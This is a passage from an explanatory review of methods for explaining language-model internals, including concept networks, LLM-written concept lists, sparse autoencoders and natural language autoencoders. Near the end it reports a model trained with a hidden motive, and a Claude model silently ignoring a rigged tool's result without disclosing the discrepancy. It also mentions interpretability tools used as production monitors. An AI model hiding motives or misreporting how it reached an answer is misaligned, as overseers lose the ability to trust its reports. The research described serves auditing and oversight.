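For a wood frog, "frog" is what psychologists call a basic-level concept, the name most people would use. "Animal" scores lower because wood frogs are a tiny share of animals, and "freeze-tolerant frog" scores lower because people rarely call a wood frog that. Wikipedia has no such score, and a category's depth in the graph is a poor substitute.

### Training a network to recognise concepts

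Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained a network to predict a word's concepts from its vector, rather than comparing words with concept names. They call this method neural vector conceptualization. The vectors came from word2vec, a 2013 model that gives each word a single vector whatever the context. The researchers kept the 637 concepts that had at least 100 sufficiently representative instances. The network learned to output a value near 1 for each training word's concepts in the Microsoft graph and near 0 for the others.

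Training can correct plain similarity scores by lowering the score of an unrelated concept whose name happens to lie close to the word, and raising the score of a related one whose name lies far away. For "listening", which was not among the training words, the 25 closest concepts by cosine similarity included "personality", "filling" and "great". The trained network gave these low scores, but it also gave low scores to "speaker", "phone" and "organ", which Schwarzenberg and colleagues consider reasonable matches. They still judged the network's top 25 to be better overall.

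The network did much worse on a larger test. On words it hadn't seen, 43% of the concepts it assigned were correct on average, and it found only 16% of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.22 out of 1. "Province" scored 0.81 and "choreographer" 0.76, while "dish", "meal" and "salad" scored 0. The cutoff may be part of the problem, since a concept counted only if the network's output for it was at least 0.5, and many sensible concepts scored lower. Ranking the concepts instead would remove the need for a cutoff.

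Schwarzenberg and colleagues don't report the same scores for cosine similarity, so the evidence for training a network comes mainly from a few words they examined by hand. They also see an advantage in the network giving high scores to only a few concepts. But the training data had 524 wrong concepts for every right one, so a network could learn to give low scores to nearly everything without learning much about meaning.

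A more basic drawback of training is that it can hide associations in the model being explained. Suppose a model places viral marketing close to disease. CES would show this by ranking "Viral marketing" highly for a sentence about a virus. A network trained on correct labels would learn to suppress the match, because the graph doesn't list viruses under marketing. The resulting list would describe the text better but would be a less accurate description of the model. A trained network shows what information someone could extract from a vector, while plain similarity shows what lies close to it. Training also requires labelled examples for every concept and has to be repeated for each new model.

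### Lists written by a language model

A language model can write a list of concepts for a specific task. One describes the task, asks for concepts that would help, removes duplicates, and embeds the names as usual. Xiong used a version of this method for five areas of WordNet, including animals and food. GPT-4o wrote a list of yes-or-no attributes for each area, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs" for animals, and then marked which attributes each entry had.

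A list of concepts written by a language model on request fits the task closely because the request describes the task. For restaurant reviews, the model could suggest "slow service", "friendly staff" and "will not come back". Wikipedia has no categories like these. The list can also cover tone, intention and everyday events.

Bidusa and Markovitch object that using an outside language model to choose the concepts means trusting one black box to help explain another. The objection is weaker if the outside model only suggests names, because the scores still come from the model under study and anyone can read the whole list. The category searches aren't fully independent either, since both use the similarities of the model under study to decide which categories to keep.

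Omissions from the list are the harder problem. If a language model wrote concepts for explaining decisions on job applications and left out "political activism", no explanation could mention it, and readers wouldn't notice the omission. Generating lists with several models from different companies would show how much the list depends on the model used. The objection to using an outside model is strongest when that model also decides which concepts apply, as GPT-4o did for Xiong, because its mistakes then become part of the labels used to check the explanations.

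### How models encode hierarchies

The sources so far either take their hierarchy from outside the model or have none. Xiong tested whether the broader of two concepts can be identified from a model's own vectors. Cosine similarity can't identify it, because "eagle" is as similar to "bird" as "bird" is to "eagle".

Xiong's method gives each attribute a direction in the space and a threshold. The direction for "can fly" is the one that best separates the vectors of animals that can fly from those of animals that can't, and the threshold is halfway between the two groups' averages. An animal counts as able to fly if its vector lies beyond the threshold. A concept with several attributes, such as birds of prey, which fly and hunt, is the region where all of them hold.

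Each concept then has a profile of values, one for each attribute. If A is a kind of B, it should have whatever attributes are prominent in B, so the score for "A is a kind of B" is

```
inclusion(A in B) = Σ w(Bₘ) × σ(Aₘ) / Σ w(Bₘ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)  and  w(x) = log(1 + eˣ)
```

*A*ₘ and *B*ₘ are the two concepts' values for attribute *m*, and the sums run over all the attributes. In a small example with only two attributes, "flies" and "hunts", "bird" has the profile (1, 0) and "eagle" has (0.71, 0.71). The score for eagles being birds is 0.67, and the score for birds being eagles is 0.62. The cosine is 0.71 in both directions.

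Xiong tried this on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the results with WordNet's links. For animals, the best F1 was 77.1 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for a simpler method based on average vectors and 47.3 for random directions. Scores for events and mental concepts were lower, between 61 and 70. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored 57.1 and the simpler one 60.5, although Xiong writes that the method did better throughout.

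Combining concepts worked less well than the theory suggests. The overlap of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the top results included "pony", "stallion" and "foal", which are related to horses but not to zebras.

The vectors therefore contain some information about which concept is broader, but extracting it required labelled examples for every attribute, and checking it required WordNet. Researchers still need a human-made hierarchy as a standard, even if they could eventually extract a rough one from the model.

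### Concepts found inside the model

Another approach is to look for groups in the representations and name them afterwards. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) did this with input embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to tokens before taking context into account. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and used a standard algorithm to find groups with more internal links than expected by chance. The number of neighbours controls the level of detail. In ALBERT, a 2019 model, 100 neighbours gave 8 groups and 6 neighbours gave 8,626.

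The broad groups included names of people and places. Finer ones separated personal names from place names and then divided places by country, much as Wikipedia's editors do. At the finest level, the groups followed the forms of words more than their meanings. When Khatir and colleagues checked the groups of names and places against existing databases, average precision was 0.81 with 75 neighbours and 0.76 with 50 or 25. This method doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, but the groups have no labels. They also describe single tokens, so they can't explain a sentence. A token like "virus" has the same input embedding in a text about flu as in one about computers.

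Sparse autoencoders avoid that limitation because they find features in activity that already reflects the context. They can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models describe each feature, along with five new ways to score the descriptions. This moves the problem of trust from the concepts to their descriptions, because the features come from the model under study but another opaque model describes them. These descriptions can score well even when parts of the autoencoder are random.

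Sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. For language models, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence that automatic descriptions can predict when a neuron will be active, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether this holds for models whose designs are secret. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could label a model's neurons directly, but they would still need to test the labels on new examples, as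 Dalal and colleagues did for image models.

### Translating activity into text

A sentence can express relations that a list of concept names can't, such as who is afraid of whom. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal vectors into short passages of text. The method trains two copies of the model, one to write a description of a vector and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. After training, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between vectors.

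A vector can also be rebuilt from meaningless category names, so the two copies might have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse. Translation would probably have destroyed a code based on word choice, so the information seems to lie in the descriptions' meaning.

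The descriptions are often wrong, however. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by other means. A category list contains little except themes, so it lacks the details but can't contain an invented quotation.

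The extra expressiveness matters most for questions that aren't about subjects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions and in less than 3% without them. That rate is low, but it's hard to see how a list of Wikipedia categories could express a hidden motive. The method takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every vector and both copies need training for each new model.

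Other translation methods have different trade-offs. *LatentQA* describes a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activity. It learns from question-answer pairs, so researchers need examples where they already have a good idea of what the activity represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as preliminary work. It reads out the concepts at a middle layer as individual tokens. Fitting it takes some effort, but it then needs only one matrix per layer, so using it takes almost as little compute as using CES.

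Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, one of the largest in the field, has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's activity into text is one approach that is working, and Anthropic uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its models in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

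### Checking one source against another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their descriptions with sparse autoencoder features. The two were generally consistent, but the comparison is imprecise because a description is often more specific than any feature.

In one case, researchers used features as a separate test of a hypothesis suggested by text descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum before using the tool. The researchers then estimated how much each feature had contributed to the answer, and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem.

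Xiong's experiment also combined sources. WordNet supplied the names and is-a links, and GPT-4o supplied the attributes, which WordNet doesn't list. The links provided a standard that GPT-4o hadn't written.

### Where the category graph is still a sensible choice

The sources differ on several points at once:

| Source | Names | Breadth | Is-a links | Freshness | Independent of the model? | Cost |
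|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia categories | Mostly clear | Very wide, but only subjects | Unreliable | As new as the copy | Yes | Low |
| WordNet | Clear, with definitions | General vocabulary | Good | Old | Yes | Low |
| Wikidata | Clear, often with descriptions | Very wide | Unreliable until cleaned | As new as the copy | Yes | Low, plus cleaning |
| Microsoft Concept Graph | Everyday phrases | Very wide | Scored | Old | Yes | Low |
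| List from a language model | Clear | Whatever the request covers | Usually none | As new as the writer's training | Yes, if a different model wrote it | Low |
| Autoencoder features | Need labels | Part of what the model represents | None supplied | Same as the model | No | High |
| Translation into text | Full sentences | Almost anything | None | Same as the model | No | Highest |

Categories are most useful for describing the subjects of a large and varied collection, such as news or encyclopedia articles. A language model could also list these subjects, but a list of several thousand would be hard to check for gaps, and Wikipedia's editors have already done much of that checking.

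They also suit models available only as an online service, because neuron labels and the translation methods need access to the model's internals.

Wikipedia's categories also work well for comparing models, because the same categories can describe any number of them. Two autoencoders trained on different models have different features, which someone has to match before comparing the models. WordNet has the same advantage as Wikipedia, but it has few entries for particular events and organizations.

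A public list that existed before the model is useful when people have reason to distrust whoever chose the concepts. A company explaining its own hiring software could leave an awkward concept out of a list it wrote itself. If it instead used every category at a fixed depth in a published copy of Wikipedia, an outsider could rebuild the list and check that nothing was missing. The outsider would still have to add concepts such as "sounds nervous" by hand.
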